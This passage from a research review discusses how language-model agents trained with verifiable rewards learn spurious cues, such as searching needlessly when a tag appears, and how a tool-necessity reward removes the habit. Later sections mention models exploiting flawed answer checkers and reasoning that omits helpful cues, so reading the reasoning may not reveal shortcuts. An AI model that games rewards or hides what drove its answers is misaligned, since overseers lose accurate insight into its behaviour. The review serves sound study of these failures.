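The shortcut seems to disappear somewhere between 80% and 70%. In CoinRun, by contrast, exceptions in just 2% of levels corrected much of the behaviour. The penalty for a mistake may explain the difference. The CoinRun agent lost the whole reward when it ran past the coin, but a language model that searches needlessly can ignore the results and still solve the problem. If all eight answers to a cued mathematical problem are correct, and two of them began with a search, GRPO gives all eight an advantage of zero, so nothing discourages the search.

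The exact threshold is uncertain because each row comes from a single run with one random seed. The study tested only one cue, and the threshold may differ for other cues or with longer training.

### Whether needless searches harm the answers

*Spurious Tool Use* argues that an unnecessary search need not reduce accuracy, so tests of final answers can miss the shortcut. For example, the web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 points, but accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with the tag than without it.

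The answer-tag instruction, by contrast, lowered accuracy by 8.6 points on DeepMath and 11.8 points on GSM8K, and a tester who compared final answers with and without it would have noticed the drop. The extra searches can't explain the whole drop. If the search rate counts the problems on which the agent searched, at most 9.5 of the 11.8 points on GSM8K could come from extra searches, even if every one of them had turned a correct answer into a wrong one. At correlations of 70% and 60%, the instruction caused no extra searches on GSM8K, yet accuracy was about 3 points lower with it. On DeepMath, the instruction had already lowered accuracy by 3.6 points before any training.

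An instruction about the form of the answer may affect a model's work in ways that a meaningless tag doesn't. The answer-tag results therefore combine the effect of the shortcut with any effect of the instruction, so the two meaningless tags are a better test of whether needless searches do harm. Those tags produced gaps of 0.6 to 2.8 points, which are small enough to be chance in single runs.

### Competence or the choice of tool

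The programming cues produced no comparable shortcut. They accompanied every mathematical problem in training, but two of the three changed the use of Python by less than one point when added to factual questions from the same source as the training set. The third, a line from a Python script, raised Python use by 5.2 points, but it also raised it by 4.1 points in an agent trained without cues.

The study attributes this difference to competence. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematical problems stayed between 45% and 50%. The agent had learned to search effectively but made little progress with Python. If this explanation is right, agents could become more prone to such shortcuts as they improve.

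However, only one tool was learned well, so the effect of competence can't be separated from the effects of other differences between searching and programming. The reward may also matter more than competence. Searching turned many wrong answers into right ones, so GRPO would tend to reinforce it whenever the cue was present. Python produced few such gains. An agent that could already use Python perfectly before training might form no shortcut either, because there would be little left to reinforce.

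A better test would be to train agents on mathematical problems they can learn to solve with Python, until accuracy rises as it did for the factual questions. If the programming cues then triggered needless use of Python, that would support the explanation. The test would need several seeds, since every training run in the study used only one.

### Rewarding the decision to use a tool

To remove the shortcut, the researchers added a tool-necessity reward. For each tool call, a language model judges whether a competent model would need that tool to answer the question, and each unnecessary call lowers the reward by 0.5. In the earlier example of eight correct answers, the two that began with a search would earn 0.5 instead of 1. Their advantage would be about −1.7, and that of the other six would be about +0.6.

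With this reward, the agent searched on at most 0.3% of the math problems, with or without the cue. On GSM8K with the answer-tag instruction, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 91.8%. Changing the reward worked here because the original reward didn't measure the fault.

The reported results with this reward cover only mathematical problems, for which searching is rarely useful, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it. The judge is also a learned predictor and could have its own shortcuts. If it labeled every search on a question containing numbers as unnecessary, for example, the agent would learn to avoid those searches.

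### What pretraining changes

Most of the game-playing agents started from random weights, so what a cue means to people had no effect on what they learned. Language models have already learned from large amounts of text, in which references are associated with looking things up and notebook headers with Python.

*Spurious Tool Use* swapped the cues to test the effect of their meaning. Programming cues now accompanied every factual question in training. The agent again learned to search, and the correlation was as strong as before, but the cues no longer suggested searching. They increased searches on mathematical problems by at most 3.5 points. When search cues accompanied the mathematical problems in training, they increased Python use on factual questions by at most 2.2 points.

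This fits the finding that classifiers rely more on features that are easier to learn, if pretraining makes some associations easier to learn than others. The association from pretraining wasn't enough by itself, since the search cues had almost no effect before reinforcement learning. Mismatched cues may also just take more than 30 steps to learn.

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a model's existing responses to useful cues. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that beginning a model's answers to mathematical problems with words such as "Okay" or "Alright" recovered much of the accuracy that reinforcement learning would have added, without any such training. The training may therefore work partly by making helpful openings more likely.

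Results from Qwen models need particular caution. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) discusses an earlier finding that the related Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard tests even when their rewards were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. It hypothesizes that such training makes the models retrieve memorized answers. Memorization doesn't explain the difference between cued and uncued problems in the tool study, but it is a reason to repeat the study with models from other developers.

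### Other habits learned from verifiable rewards

A model can also learn to ignore part of its prompt if that part never changes in training. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K problems with prompts that always asked for the final answer in a box. A model that always used a box, whatever the prompt asked for, would therefore have earned the full reward. After training, they asked the model to put its answer after four hash marks instead, which it had done 95.45% of the time before training.

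In four of five training runs, this share fell by 35.33, 35.94, 69.83 and 74.37 percentage points, and nearly all the answers that broke the new instruction still used a box. In the fifth run, the share rose by 2.50 points. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a study with a single seed could have missed the effect. The same four runs got worse when the researchers reworded the request. Models trained with hash marks had no similar problem and still used a box at least 99.55% of the time when asked. The models may have been more familiar with boxed answers from earlier training.

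This resembles how the Sokoban models kept using the old names of the moves after supervised fine-tuning, but here the habit came from reinforcement learning.

There is also evidence in the other direction. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) followed language models through training with verifiable rewards and measured how much accuracy they lost when irrelevant statements were added to a mathematics test. This loss tended to shrink as the models' reasoning came closer to what the study considers an ideal causal structure. But the measure of causal structure was coarse, and in one group of models the number of ideal structures went from 0 to 1, back to 0 and then to 2. The irrelevant statements had also not been correlated with the reward in training, so a model could become better at ignoring unfamiliar distractions while learning to rely on a cue that had always predicted the reward.

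Weak answer checks can produce similar behaviour for a different reason. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models exploit gaps in the programs that check their answers. This is reward hacking, because the flawed check counts the behaviour as a success.

### Whether the written reasoning mentions the cue

Unlike game-playing agents, many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A tester might detect a shortcut by reading this reasoning, for example if the model writes that it is searching because of the web-index tag. This works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the answer. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason at length produce more faithful reasoning than other models, but that their reasoning is not always faithful.

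A model may be less likely to mention a cue when the cue helps it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave hints to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. During training, a spurious cue is a helpful hint, because it points to the action that earns the reward. If the same pattern holds for learned cues, a developer who reads the model's reasoning during training would see almost no sign of the shortcut. The study doesn't establish this, because its hints were in the prompt and the model hadn't learned them from rewards.

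According to the survey, models often reveal an intention to hack their reward when the hack takes several steps of reasoning, but frequently leave it out when the hack is simple. Calling a search tool in response to a tag takes a single decision, so it is more like the simple case.

Testers can change the cue and observe what the model does, as the tool study did, rather than rely on the model's own account. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) uses a similar test for mathematical reasoning. It trains models on problems without hints, then adds hints with wrong values to new problems and measures whether the answers change. Comparing these changes with the written reasoning can show whether a cue affects the answer and whether the model mentions it.
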